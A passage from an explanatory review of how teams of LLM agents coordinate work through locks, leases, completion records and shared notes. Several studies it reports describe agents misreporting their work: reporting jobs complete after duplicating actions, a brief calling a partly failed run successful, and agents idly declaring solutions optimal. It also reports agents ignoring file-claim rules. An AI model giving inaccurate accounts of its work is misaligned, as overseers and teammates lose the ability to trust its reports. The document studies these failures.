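which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In their results, however, redundancy is the fraction of subtasks that more than one agent performed.

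Text similarity and duplicated work can differ greatly. If B and C write reports on two different functions, the texts may be very similar even though none of their work overlaps. If both research the same company and reach opposite conclusions, they have duplicated the research, but their texts may be less similar. A redundancy of 0.50 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that agents duplicated half the work.

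| Team | Redundancy | Success | Turns | Success per token (single agent = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0 | 46.6% | 7.2 | 100 |
| Independent | 0.48 | 37.0% | 11.4 | 63 |
| Decentralised | 0.50 | 47.7% | 26.1 | 35 |
| Centralised | 0.41 | 46.3% | 27.7 | 32 |
| Hybrid | 0.46 | 45.2% | 44.3 | 20 |

Centralised teams had the lowest redundancy of the four, as expected when an orchestrator gives each sub-agent its own part. Their redundancy was 0.41, compared with 0.50 for decentralised teams, but they were no more successful and no cheaper to run. Independent agents had almost the same redundancy as decentralised ones but succeeded much less often. Their outputs are only joined together, so a second answer can't correct the first as it can when agents debate.

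### Redundancy, success and cost

Kim and colleagues also used a regression to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Redundancy by itself had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.78). They found weak evidence that it helps more in larger teams (p = 0.034), but they tested 19 effects, and this one was not significant after their correction for multiple tests. They put the benefit at about five percentage points for four agents. They calculated this by multiplying raw values by a coefficient for standardised ones, which they warn against elsewhere in the paper.

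Another analysis found that, where redundancy was above 0.50, higher redundancy was associated with less success. The correlation was only −0.136, so redundancy would account for less than 2% of the variation in success. The suggested optimum of around 0.41, the typical value for centralised teams, is too precise for such a weak relationship.

The regression was very unlikely to detect a clear effect because it used the same redundancy value for each kind of team across all six benchmarks. It therefore can't show whether duplication is more harmful in some tasks than others, and it can't reliably separate the effect of redundancy from that of other differences between the teams. A better test would measure duplicated subtasks in each run and compare runs of the same team on the same task.

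The task affected scores much more than whether an orchestrator assigned the work or the agents discussed it. On financial analysis, where agents could separately investigate news, company filings and operations, centralised teams scored 63.1%, decentralised teams 60.9% and a single agent 34.9%. On PlanCraft, where an agent crafts objects in the game Minecraft, a single agent scored 56.8% and centralised teams 28.2%. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. The orchestrator assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although all of them could already see the inventory. The three assignments were different, but two were unnecessary.

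The most reliable finding in the study is that extra agents help less when a single agent already does well. The benefit typically disappears once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. That threshold does not apply everywhere, since DeLM's gains came where single agents already solved 72% and 82%. The amount of work probably explains part of the difference. The teams that Kim and colleagues tested had an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial to divide among their members, whereas DeLM's agents worked for much longer and could use more tokens than a single agent.

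## Locks with and without a record of finished work

A lock protects a task only while an agent holds the lock. In the household example, once agent C has finished the totals and released its lock, agent B can lock the task and write the totals again. Both agents have followed the rules, and they never worked on the same task at the same time.

### Why a lock can't double as a record

This kind of repetition can be expensive even if agents never get in each other's way. Suppose they take turns, and each picks one of $m$ tasks at random without knowing which are finished. The average number of turns before the team has done every task is

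$$m\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{m}\right).$$

For the six household subtasks this comes to 14.7 turns, almost nine of which repeat finished work. For 20 tasks it is 72 turns, 52 of them wasted. Real agents would do better because B would probably notice C's file, not because of the lock.

The team needs a completion record separate from its locks. Never releasing the lock on a finished task wouldn't be enough, because B couldn't tell whether C had finished or had crashed halfway. Some of Cursor's agents did crash while holding their lock. A *lease* deals with crashes by expiring after a set time unless its holder renews it, but an expired lease doesn't show whether the work was finished either.

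B also has to check the record after taking the lock. If B checks first, C may finish the task and release the lock before B takes it, and B will then lock a finished task that was still open when it checked.

### How grite stores tasks and leases

In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) measured how much a completion record adds to locks. The experiment used grite, a task tracker that Sarkar helped build for coding agents.

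Grite keeps its data in git, separately from the project's ordinary files, and needs no central server. The data is a log of events, such as an agent closing task 6, each with the agent's identity and the time. Agents add events to the log but never change old ones. Each agent has its own copy of the log and exchanges updates with the others through git's usual commands.

Because agents add events separately, their copies can differ for a while. Grite therefore uses a *conflict-free replicated data type* (CRDT), a data structure whose copies reach the same state once they contain the same events, regardless of arrival order. If two agents change a task's title, grite keeps the later change and uses fixed rules to break ties. If they add different labels, grite keeps both. Sarkar compared this with a tracker that stores each task as a whole record and keeps only the latest version. That tracker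 lost one of the two labels.

The merge guarantees only that the copies end up the same. If B and C both write the totals while their copies are out of date, the merged log will show one finished task even though the user paid for the work twice.

An agent takes a lease before starting a task, renews it while working and releases it at the end. Grite's source code sets the default lease to five minutes, so an agent that waits twelve minutes for a test run without renewing could lose the task to a teammate while still working on it.

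Neul Labs says on the project page for *Grite* that its locks prevent conflicting work. By default, though, an agent that encounters another agent's lease gets only a warning and can continue. A lease on a task also doesn't conflict with a lease on a file, so one agent can hold the task of adding up the totals while another holds the file where the totals belong.

### Thirty-two scripted agents

The agents in Sarkar's experiment were simple programs, not language models, and their tasks were abstract units with no code to write. Between 2 and 32 agents picked tasks from a pool of fixed size, so larger teams had more competition for each task. Sarkar compared three conditions:

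- **No coordination:** agents pick any task, including one that a teammate is doing or has done.
- **Locks only:** an agent must get a lease before it starts, and backs off if another agent holds one.
- **Locks and shared state:** agents also check which tasks are finished and skip those.

The *duplicate-work rate* is the share of completions that redo an already completed task. If $d$ is this rate and $g$ is the number of distinct tasks the team completes per round, the total number of completions per round is

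$$\frac{g}{1-d}.$$

The table gives Sarkar's averages for 32 agents, with the total and the number of repeats calculated from them.

| | No coordination | Locks only | Locks and shared state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-work rate | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Distinct tasks per round | 2.33 | 3.84 | 8.00 |
| All completions per round | 10.6 | 10.7 | 8.0 |
| Repeats per round | 8.3 | 6.8 | 0 |

Locks raised the number of distinct tasks completed by 65%, while total completions, including repeats, barely changed. Adding the record of finished work then doubled the number of distinct tasks completed, even though total completions fell by a quarter. The team got more done because it redirected its effort to unfinished tasks.

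Locks removed only about 1.5 of the 8.3 repeats per round. The other 6.8 came from agents redoing tasks that no agent still held, which a lock can't prevent.

The average of exactly 8.00 over several random runs may be a ceiling. For example, the agents might have emptied the pool in a fixed number of rounds. The team with shared state might have completed more tasks if more had been available.

### More redone work with locks than without

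Sarkar also ran a separate simulation with especially heavy competition for tasks, and searched its log for particular failures.

| Detected events | No coordination | Locks only | Locks and shared state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redoing a finished task | 36 | 180 | 0 |
| Overwriting another agent's entry | 104 | 192 | 12 |
| Repeated refusal of a lease | 0 | 128 | 12 |

Agents redid finished tasks five times as often with locks as without them. Sarkar explains that a lease doesn't stop an agent from redoing what a teammate finished earlier. That accounts for why agents still repeat tasks when they use locks, but not for why they do so more often.

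A likely reason is that locks make agents duplicate work one after another instead of all at once. Suppose four agents want the same task. Without locks, they all start at once and finish at about the same time. Sarkar's software may not count all of these as redone work, because it has a separate label for agents that race to close a task. With locks, one agent gets the lease and does the task while the other three are refused. Those three can each get the lease later, and without a record of finished work, each one that does will repeat the task.

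These figures are also counts, and Sarkar doesn't say how many tasks the agents completed in each condition, so rates can't be calculated. If the agents with locks completed many more tasks, they could have redone a smaller share of their work than the counts suggest. In the 32-agent experiment, where rates are available, locks reduced duplication.

The completion record also cut repeated refusals from 128 to 12, presumably because agents no longer queued for tasks that were already done.

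### A zero that follows from the rules

The scripted agents always consulted the record and skipped finished tasks. An agent that checks the record while holding the lease can't redo a completed task, so the rate of 0.00 follows from the rules and would be the same for any number of agents. The simulation is more informative about the other two conditions because it shows how much duplication locks fail to prevent, though the amounts depend on the size of the pool and how the agents pick tasks.

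Sarkar concludes that locks and shared state are both necessary, but the experiment did not test shared state alone. Without locks, two agents could still start the same task at the same time, though this is rare when tasks are short and numerous. In that case, the record of finished work might prevent most duplication by itself.

Sarkar's simulation also leaves out partial overlap between tasks, because its tasks are abstract. Carlini's agents held locks on different tasks but still wrote the same helper functions, which would not count as duplication in the simulation.

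### Claims and records with real agents

A language model may ignore a lease, and Sarkar has not yet measured how often that happens. In a similar test, Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, told agents to stay out of a teammate's file. In five runs with Claude Opus 4.8, every agent put its new code in a separate file. This is encouraging, but an agent that broke the rule a third of the time would still pass five such tests about one time in eight. An agent also has to see a claim before it can respect it, and in a run that *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes, seeing the claim depended on rereading the right note.

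The record can also be wrong, and if C marks the totals as finished when they don't work, other agents will skip a task that still needs doing. Agent teams in Claude Code, an experimental feature that is off by default, share a list that marks each task as pending, in progress or completed. A file lock stops two agents from claiming the same task. Users can add a check, which could be the tests in the case of C's totals, that runs when an agent tries to mark a task as completed. If the check fails, the task can't be marked as completed.

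Or C may finish the work and crash before recording it. Single actions have the same problem, as when a connection fails and an agent can't tell whether its email went out. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested agents on unclear failures like this. GPT-6 Sol repeated an action that had already gone through in 20% of the affected runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 23%. In 90% of all runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the job as completed, so a reader of that report would have had no reason to look for the duplicate.

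Checking before retrying reduced duplicate actions from about 42% to 20% in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026). In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, however, even a perfectly accurate view of the current state only lowered GPT-6 Sol's rate of duplicates from 20% to 18%, because that view left out requests still under way. A team whose list shows only finished work has the same problem, so the list also needs an "in progress" status.

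The DeLM system of Mao and colleagues tracks whether each agent's session is still running, so other agents can tell abandoned work from slow work without waiting for a lease to expire. If the agent that claimed the work has stopped before finishing, an agent that needs the result builds it, starting from whatever the first agent had shared.

There is some evidence that a shared list with both claims and completions helps real agents. In CooperBench's *team harness ablation report*, pairs of GPT-5.5 agents succeeded on 31 of 50 tasks with all their coordination tools and on 20 without the task list. Removing the list removed both claims and completions, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The report also measured whether the program passed its tests, not how much work the agents repeated. CooperBench reports that the lead agent spent turns reminding its teammate to mark items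 as done.

### Two agents in one room

In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) tested file claims on larger programming jobs with real models. Their system puts two or more agents in a shared folder, where a CRDT merges changes to the same file within about two seconds. The agents have tools to claim and release files, broadcast messages, and check which files their teammates hold. The system refuses a claim on a file that a teammate already holds. The instructions tell agents to claim each file before writing to it and to announce when they finish, but nothing stops an agent from writing to an unclaimed file.

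AgentRoom has no separate list of finished tasks. Agents can learn what is done from the announcements and from the files themselves.

In the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents had ten minutes to build a financial ledger with several currencies, fraud checks and a tamper-evident history. Cho and Lee had another copy of Sonnet 4.6 grade the finished code on coverage of the requirements, signs of correctness, code quality and tests. Afterwards, they started each program and checked ten basic capabilities, such as creating an account and rejecting a transaction that doesn't balance.

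| Arrangement | Judge's score (0 to 1) | Scored runs | Capabilities out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three roles in sequence, as in ChatDev | 0.333 | 6 | 1.46 |
| Two agents working separately, files combined at the end | 0.456 | 12 | 1.00 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 32 | 3.67 |
| Two agents sharing files | 0.575 | 11 | 4.91 |
| Sharing files, with instructions to cooperate | 0.588 | 7 | 4.70 |
| Full AgentRoom, two agents | 0.669 | 14 | 5.06 |

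The capability tests cover a slightly different set of runs. They apparently include seven runs with the sequence of roles that crashed before producing any code.

Two agents that worked separately did worse than one. When a program combined their files, the version with the later timestamp replaced the other, so one agent's main server file silently overwrote its teammate's. With so few runs, the gap in the judge's scores could easily be due to chance, but the capability tests are strong evidence that the separate agents did worse. Every combined program started but failed all the other tests. A better merge method might have saved some of this work, so the result is better evidence against overwriting files than against working in parallel. Two agents that shared a folder without any other coordination did at least as well as one.

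Full AgentRoom scored 0.213 higher than the separate agents (p = 0.003), and both used about 1,075 seconds of agent time. The single agent had the same ten-minute limit but used only 550 seconds, so its lower score doesn't show that AgentRoom makes better use of the same budget.

### Coordination or shared files?

Cho and Lee conclude that the gain came from coordination (claiming files, announcing progress and checking what teammates are doing) rather than the merging technology. The judge's scores support this conclusion, since sharing files raised the score by 0.031 over a single agent, the instructions to cooperate added 0.013, and the coordination tools added 0.081.

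In the capability tests, however, two agents that only shared files achieved about nine-tenths of full AgentRoom's gain over a single agent. The single agent managed 3.67 capabilities, the two agents sharing files 4.91, and full AgentRoom 5.06. With the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, even the judge scored file sharing (0.657) and full AgentRoom (0.662) almost the same.

Cho and Lee acknowledge that, given the number of runs, the coordination tools may have had no effect, and they now claim only the order of the average scores. Earlier, the conference abstract of *AgentRoom* stated that removing the tools eliminated most of the gain, and the project's page, *AgentRoom* (2026), attributed roughly 86% of the gain to the tools. The page also withdraws a much larger claim from the start of the project, partly because a bug had kept the agents from sharing their edits.

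Sharing files may have helped so much because it gives agents a rough record of finished work. An agent that can see its teammate's finished server file has less reason to write another, whereas agents in separate folders can't see that one exists. This is a guess, since Cho and Lee didn't measure duplicated work, but it would fit Sarkar's simulation, in which the record contributed more than the locks.

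The judge is a weak point in the argument for coordination. It saw at most 4 kilobytes of each file and 30 kilobytes in total, so it may have missed much of a program with 15 or more files. A judge from another company, GPT-5.4, was stricter but ranked the programs similarly (a correlation of 0.86 over 26 runs). This makes bias towards Anthropic's models less of a concern, but agreement between two models that read the code doesn't establish that it works.

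### Fewer abandoned jobs

Cho and Lee's most reliable result, which doesn't depend on the model judge, is how often agents quit after writing only one or two files. Across three models and four tasks, this happened in 40 of 131 runs with one agent (31%) and 5 of 94 runs with AgentRoom (5%).

Part of the improvement must come from having a second agent, because a job is abandoned only if both quit. If each agent quit independently 31% of the time, both would quit in about 9% of runs. This redundancy would account for most of the drop, though the estimate is rough because the quitting rate varied between models and tasks.

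On the ledger task, the judge's average score fell from 0.669 with two agents to 0.553 with three and 0.489 with four, which is lower than the score with one agent. Cho and Lee suspect that a single message channel becomes overloaded, but they haven't tested this.

A log from a four-agent run shows another way claims can fail. Two agents announced they were taking the same two files. Each noticed the conflict and gave up both files, so nobody had them for twelve seconds. One agent then took them back, but almost five minutes later it still hadn't created the file for transactions, and another agent wrote it instead. The team ended with 65 of 66 tests passing.

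### When agents skip the claim

Real agents often didn't follow the claiming rule. Cho and Lee checked 65 runs of the ledger task for files that agents had changed but never claimed, and found at least one in 26 runs (40%). Those runs scored higher on average than the runs in which agents had claimed every file (0.67 compared with 0.58).

This doesn't mean that agents can safely ignore claims. The records don't show who wrote what, so Cho and Lee couldn't count how often an agent changed a file that a teammate had claimed, which is the more serious violation. Some unclaimed writes may also be useful, as when an agent fills a gap its teammates left. In one three-agent run, a one-line error in an agent's file was blocking the tests, and a teammate fixed it. A strict lock would have prevented that repair, which is one reason Cho and Lee left their claims unenforced.

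File claims didn't always prevent duplicated work either. When Cho and Lee repeated the ledger task in the programming language Rust, two GPT-5.4 agents defined the same four data types in different files, with slightly different contents. They excluded this run from AgentRoom's average, which was 0.740, compared with 0.714 for a single agent. Including the run would lower AgentRoom's average to 0.708.

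## Shared notes and boards that agents must remember to read

The scripted agents that used grite checked the shared record before every task, but a language model may read a shared file only once.

In *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), several agents look for better solutions to one problem, such as making a program run faster, and an automatic evaluator scores each attempt. Each agent has its own workspace and access to three shared folders, which hold scored attempts, notes and reusable procedures. The agents can communicate only through these folders, so the system depends heavily on agents reading them. Each agent decides what to try next and when to look at what the others have written.

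Qu and colleagues expected agents to forget about the folders, so CORAL reminds them to write notes as they work, organise the notes from time to time, and reconsider their approach when they stop improving. None of these reminders is specifically about checking what a teammate has just started.

### Writing the same two features twice

*Stateless Language Agents* follows two agents, A and B, through a four-agent CORAL run whose task was to rewrite libexpat in assembly language. Libexpat reads XML, a text format that labels data with named tags and attributes. A name in XML can have a short prefix that stands for a longer name, and the features discussed here all check that documents use these prefixes correctly. The table shows the relevant attempts, scored out of 100.

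| Time into the run | Agent | Feature submitted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h 43 min | A | Reject undeclared prefixes | 8.42 |
| 2 h 49 min | A | Reject attributes with the same full name | 8.74 |
| 2 h 51 min | B | Reject attributes with the same full name | 8.74 |
| 2 h 59 min | A | Check reserved prefixes | 9.79 |
| 3 h 02 min | B | Check reserved prefixes | 9.79 |

After A's first submission, B adopted that version as its new starting point, and both agents chose the same next feature. Their code was nearly identical, down to the name of a helper function. B had read the log of attempts at the start of its session, before A submitted the feature, and did not read it again.

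Checking again just before submitting would have been too late for B, which had already written its version. Only a claim on the task from A could have prevented the overlap, because A had no result to show until two minutes before B did.

Both agents noticed the duplication afterwards. A recorded it in the shared notes, and B filed its own result as an independent confirmation, although the evaluator had already scored A's version. Both then identified reserved prefixes as the next task. This time B posted a claim, explaining that it wanted teammates to avoid duplicating its work. But A had not listed the notes since B posted the claim, so it wrote the same feature and submitted it first.

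Suppose an agent reads the notes only when it starts a feature, and each feature takes ten minutes, about the time between A's last two submissions. A claim a teammate posts at a random moment goes unread for five minutes on average. If both agents are working on the same feature, the second typically wastes half a feature's work before it next reads the notes.

CORAL's log also marked both of B's duplicates as improvements, because CORAL compares each attempt with the version the agent started from, not with the team's best. Someone who counted improvements in the log would miss the wasted work and conclude that B was doing well.

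### What shared notes are good for

Notes help an agent use its own earlier work. When Qu and colleagues stopped a single agent from writing notes and procedures, its best program for an Anthropic speed test took 1,601 processor cycles, up from 1,350 when it could write them. Because the experiment had only one agent, it didn't test whether notes keep agents from repeating each other's work.

The four-agent team's best program took 1,103 cycles, though the team made 596 attempts and the single agent made 56. In 36% of the team's attempts, an agent built on a teammate's code. Those attempts set a new best score 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts. Part of that difference may be because agents chose to build on their teammates' most promising code.

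Old notes can also help agents recover lost work. In a CORAL run that built a compiler for the programming language Lua, one agent added a number-formatting feature and wrote a note about it. A version without the feature later scored highest. More than two hours after the note was written, another agent found it, restored the feature and raised the best score from 88.46 to 89.01. Two more agents then restored the same feature and gained nothing. One of them had started its session before the first restoration appeared in the record.

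### A reminder to look again

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference a reminder to reread would make in groups of four agents doing short arithmetic tasks. Two agents in each group had different halves of one calculation, so neither could finish without the other's result. All four could save and read values in a shared store, but their instructions described it as a private workspace and did not mention other agents.

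Every agent that needed a partner's result listed the contents of the shared store at the start, when it was still empty. Whether it looked again depended on one clause in the instructions, "check your workspace again before submitting". GPT-6 Astra agents read another agent's entry in 50 of 50 groups with that clause and in 1 of 50 without it. A second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment and got the same counts.

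The clause had little effect on Claude Sonnet 5, because its agents rarely saved their half of the calculation. They could find and use saved entries, though. When Abrahamsson and colleagues put both halves in the store beforehand, the pair succeeded in 48 of 50 groups in one version of the experiment and all 50 in the other.

CORAL's agents knew they had teammates, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The timing of the check would also have to change for programming. An agent doing the arithmetic task can still use what it finds if it checks before submitting, but by then a programming agent has already written the duplicate code. A better time to check is just after posting a claim and before writing any code, because two agents that both do this are likely to see each other's claims.

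### An advisor that assigns the experiments

*Stateless Language Agents* avoids relying on agents to read the notes. In its system, SLA, an ordinary program stores all the solutions and scores and, at regular intervals, gives a summary to an agent called the Advisor. The Advisor assigns a specific experiment to each of three Workers, and each Worker makes three attempts before the Advisor assigns work again.

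A Worker receives its assignment, its own best code so far and feedback on its last attempt. It cannot read the other Workers' files or the full history. Every agent starts each session with an empty conversation, so it carries over no outdated information about the team from earlier conversations.

The study compared SLA with CORAL on four large programming tasks, using GPT-5.5 in Codex for both. The table shows scores after a quarter of the token budget and at the end.

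| Task | CORAL, quarter | SLA, quarter | CORAL, end | SLA, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libexpat in assembly | 8.74 | 18.82 | 12.08 | 31.33 |
| Git in Zig | 19.46 | 20.42 | 22.55 | 28.84 |
| Dart in Haskell | 18.55 | 15.43 | 23.26 | 45.27 |
| Lua compiler | 82.97 | 80.22 | 90.66 | 96.15 |

SLA finished ahead on all four, although CORAL led early on two. These are single runs, so small gaps mean little. On Anthropic's speed test, where each system had three runs, SLA's programs averaged 1,112 cycles and CORAL's 1,350. The Advisor used at most about 0.5% of the tokens.

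Part of SLA's lead may come from its use of fresh conversations. In a CORAL run on GPU code, the agents repeatedly declared their solutions optimal and waited. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the run continued to a billion, and 98% of its final 1,500 sessions contained no tool calls. Restarting an agent didn't help, because CORAL resumed the conversation in which the agent had decided to stop.

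A more direct test removed only the assignments. Three SLA runs with assignments and three without continued from the same saved state for another 100 million tokens. On libexpat, the average score rose from 16.12 to 18.78 with assignments and to 16.54 without them. The advantage was smaller but still clear when the runs started from a later point. On the speed test, averages were also better with assignments, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

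The traces suggest that assignments mattered on libexpat because Workers without them tended to make the same choice, as agents in the same situation did in the earlier experiments with copies of one model. In one run without assignments, the Advisor still proposed three different tasks, but the program withheld them. All three Workers then chose to add the same feature, which decodes special characters in text, and none of them raised the score. All three also chose the same feature at one point in each of the other two runs.

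Workers without assignments also had no notes to read, so this test shows only that assignments are better than no coordination. It did not compare assignments with shared notes. Another variant kept the assignments but let Workers read the full history and one another's code. From the same starting point on libexpat, the score rose only to 16.79. This suggests that access to all of that material can slow agents down, even when they know what to work on.

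### Learning which results to share

In *Learning to Share*, Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) tried to give agents less to read. They ran three teams based on Magentic-One in parallel on the same question, and a language model chose the final answer from theirs. The three teams were meant to provide three attempts, but they often ran the same searches or extracted the same facts.

In one system, a model writes a summary of 15 to 20 words after every step. A much smaller model, the controller, then decides whether to save the step in a shared memory. If the controller saves it, every team's orchestrator can see the summary and load the full result when it seems useful. The summaries are included in the orchestrator's input, so it doesn't have to remember to open a file.

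Nobody can say in advance which steps are worth saving, so Fioresi and colleagues trained the controller by reinforcement learning. They ran each training question five times and rewarded a run for a correct final answer, with a bonus if the first team to finish was right. The controller's decision at step $t$ then received the value

$$A_t = \frac{R-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta u_t,$$

where $R$ is the run's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the five runs. The term $u_t$ is 1 if an orchestrator later loaded the saved result and the run earned some reward, and 0 otherwise. The weight $\beta$ sets how much this counts. Training makes decisions with high values more likely, while a separate penalty discourages the controller from saving everything.

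The table shows results with GPT-5.1 on GAIA and on AssistantBench, a set of realistic web tasks that allows partial credit.

| System | AssistantBench score | Time per task | GAIA score | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team | 21.7% | 724 s | 37.5% | 815 s |
| Three teams, no memory | 24.0% | 1,389 s | 47.9% | 1,005 s |
| Three teams, every step saved | 23.0% | 784 s | 44.2% | 967 s |
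| Three teams, learned memory | 26.7% | 882 s | 49.1% | 781 s |

The learned memory cut the time by 37% on AssistantBench and 22% on GAIA. Fioresi and colleagues give 44.6% and 25.1%, apparently because they divide the saving by the average of the two times instead of the original time. Accuracy on GAIA rose by only two questions out of 165. The gains on GAIA were larger with the smaller model Qwen3-32B, as accuracy rose from 24.8% to 30.4% and the time fell by 43%.

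Saving every step was also fast but lowered accuracy, which suggests that some saved results misled other teams. The learned controller was only slightly selective, saving 85% of steps on AssistantBench. Orchestrators loaded 22% of the saved results, and 69% of those went to a different team. If each percentage is a share of the one before, another team reused about 13 of every 100 steps, compared with 17 when the system saved everything. So the controller probably helped by keeping out bad results, not by increasing reuse.

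The memory contains only finished steps, so it cannot stop all three teams from starting the same search at the same time. The system also never corrects or deletes an entry, so a wrong fact from one team remains available to the others.

### A workboard with one slot per worker

Posting plans as well as results could prevent some of those simultaneous searches. *Web2BigTable* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that posts both. It answers requests for large tables, such as every Taylor Swift concert from 2010 to 2025 with its date, city and venue. An orchestrator divides the rows among up to ten workers, which search the web in parallel and share a text document called the workboard.

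The workboard has three parts:

- a checklist of all subtasks and whether each is complete
- a slot for each worker's results
- shared context, such as the columns of the table and how to format them.

Any worker can read the whole board but can write only in its own slot, so workers cannot overwrite each other's results. Workers post plans, partial findings and useful web addresses before they finish. A worker can skip searching for a row it sees in a teammate's slot, or use a good source it finds there for its own rows. But reading the board takes a tool call, which the worker has to make at the right time.

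Huang and colleagues tested the system without the workboard on WideSearch, a benchmark of 200 such requests, and on XBench-DeepSearch, where each question requires following a chain of clues. They also tested it without the orchestrator's learned strategies for dividing requests.

| System | WideSearch, tables fully correct | XBench-DeepSearch accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 38.5% | 73.0% |
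| Without the workboard | 27.5% | 60.0% |
| Without learned strategies for dividing the work | 7.0% | 41.0% |

The workboard clearly improved the results, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from less repetition. Huang and colleagues list redundant searches among the problems that occur without the workboard, but don't report how many there were. The orchestrator had already given workers different rows, so there may have been little overlap to remove. Sharing good sources and noticing gaps could account for much of the gain.

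Dividing the work well mattered even more than sharing notes about it. However, this comparison may favor the learned strategies for dividing work, because the system learned them from 20 modified versions of each benchmark's own questions. It might divide less familiar requests less well.

### Notifications instead of rereading

In *The Agent Board*, Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026) describe a board that notifies agents when something changes. Their company, Corvic, uses it for jobs that may take hours or days. For each task, the board lists a status (planned, waiting, in progress, done or failed), the assigned agents, and a description in ordinary language.

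An agent can watch one task, all tasks on a topic, or the whole board. When another agent posts a matching change, the system sends a message that starts the watching agent's next turn. If the agent is already working, the message interrupts it once its current tool calls finish. On such a board, agent A in the CORAL run could have received B's claim while A was still writing the feature. But A would have had to set up a watch first, and each watch ends after one notification, so agents can still forget to set one up or renew it.

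The message is also only as useful as the description it points to. In a simulation with a small model, Hunt and colleagues had an agent move 10, 50 or 200 database tables, leave a note and resume later with only the note. The note needed four facts, including how many tables the agent had moved and which came next. When told only to write a note for a reader who had not seen the conversation, the agent later recovered all four facts in 20 of 20 runs with 10 tables but only 1 of 20 with 200. Usually the only fact it left out was the number of tables moved. When the instructions listed the four facts to include, it recovered all four in every run.

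### Failed tasks that the board shows as done

In one case, Corvic's board showed a task as done when it was unfinished. An agent had posted a job to turn a paper written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, into a PDF, with a long brief that also asked for a report on the build and notes on the pages. The board's system assigned a new worker, which produced a PDF but stopped with an error before writing the report or the notes.

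The agent that had requested the work fixed two mistakes in the paper and posted a second task. In the brief for that task, it described the first run as an earlier successful build. The PDF had been built successfully, but the rest of the work was missing, and a reader would not learn that from the brief.

The cause was a rule that marks a task as done when its worker stops, whether the worker finished or crashed. Hunt and colleagues checked all 16 jobs that agents had delegated in this workspace. Three had failed, and the board listed all three as done, including one whose worker had crashed on its first call to the model. These three cases show that the rule is wrong, though 16 jobs are too few to estimate a failure rate.

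If the board doesn't show that a task is finished, another agent does it again, which wastes tokens but still leaves the team with the result. Marking an unfinished task as done causes every agent that trusts the board to skip it, and nobody has a reason to return to it until something that depends on it breaks.

The two errors can therefore have very different effects even if they are equally common. In a project with 20 tasks, if the board fails to record 5% of completions, agents will need about $20/0.95 \approx 21$ completions to finish, or one extra task. If it instead marks 5% of tasks as done when they are not, the chance that all 20 are finished is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

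If a worker dies and its task stays marked "in progress", other agents leave the task alone and whoever requested it may wait forever. A lease would eventually free the task, but the Agent Board doesn't use leases.

Corvic's optional instructions for larger projects include a reviewer. Under these instructions, workers move a task only as far as "review", and the reviewer compares the result with the brief before marking it as done or sending it back with a list of what is missing. The board does not enforce this, so any agent can mark any task as done. SLA avoids the problem because its Workers cannot record their own scores. A separate evaluator tests every attempt, and the Advisor receives a summary that distinguishes a crash from an experiment that ran but brought no improvement.

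Many tasks have no such evaluator, but even a basic check can catch an obviously false "done". For the PDF job, a program could have looked for the report and the page notes, found neither, and marked the task as failed.
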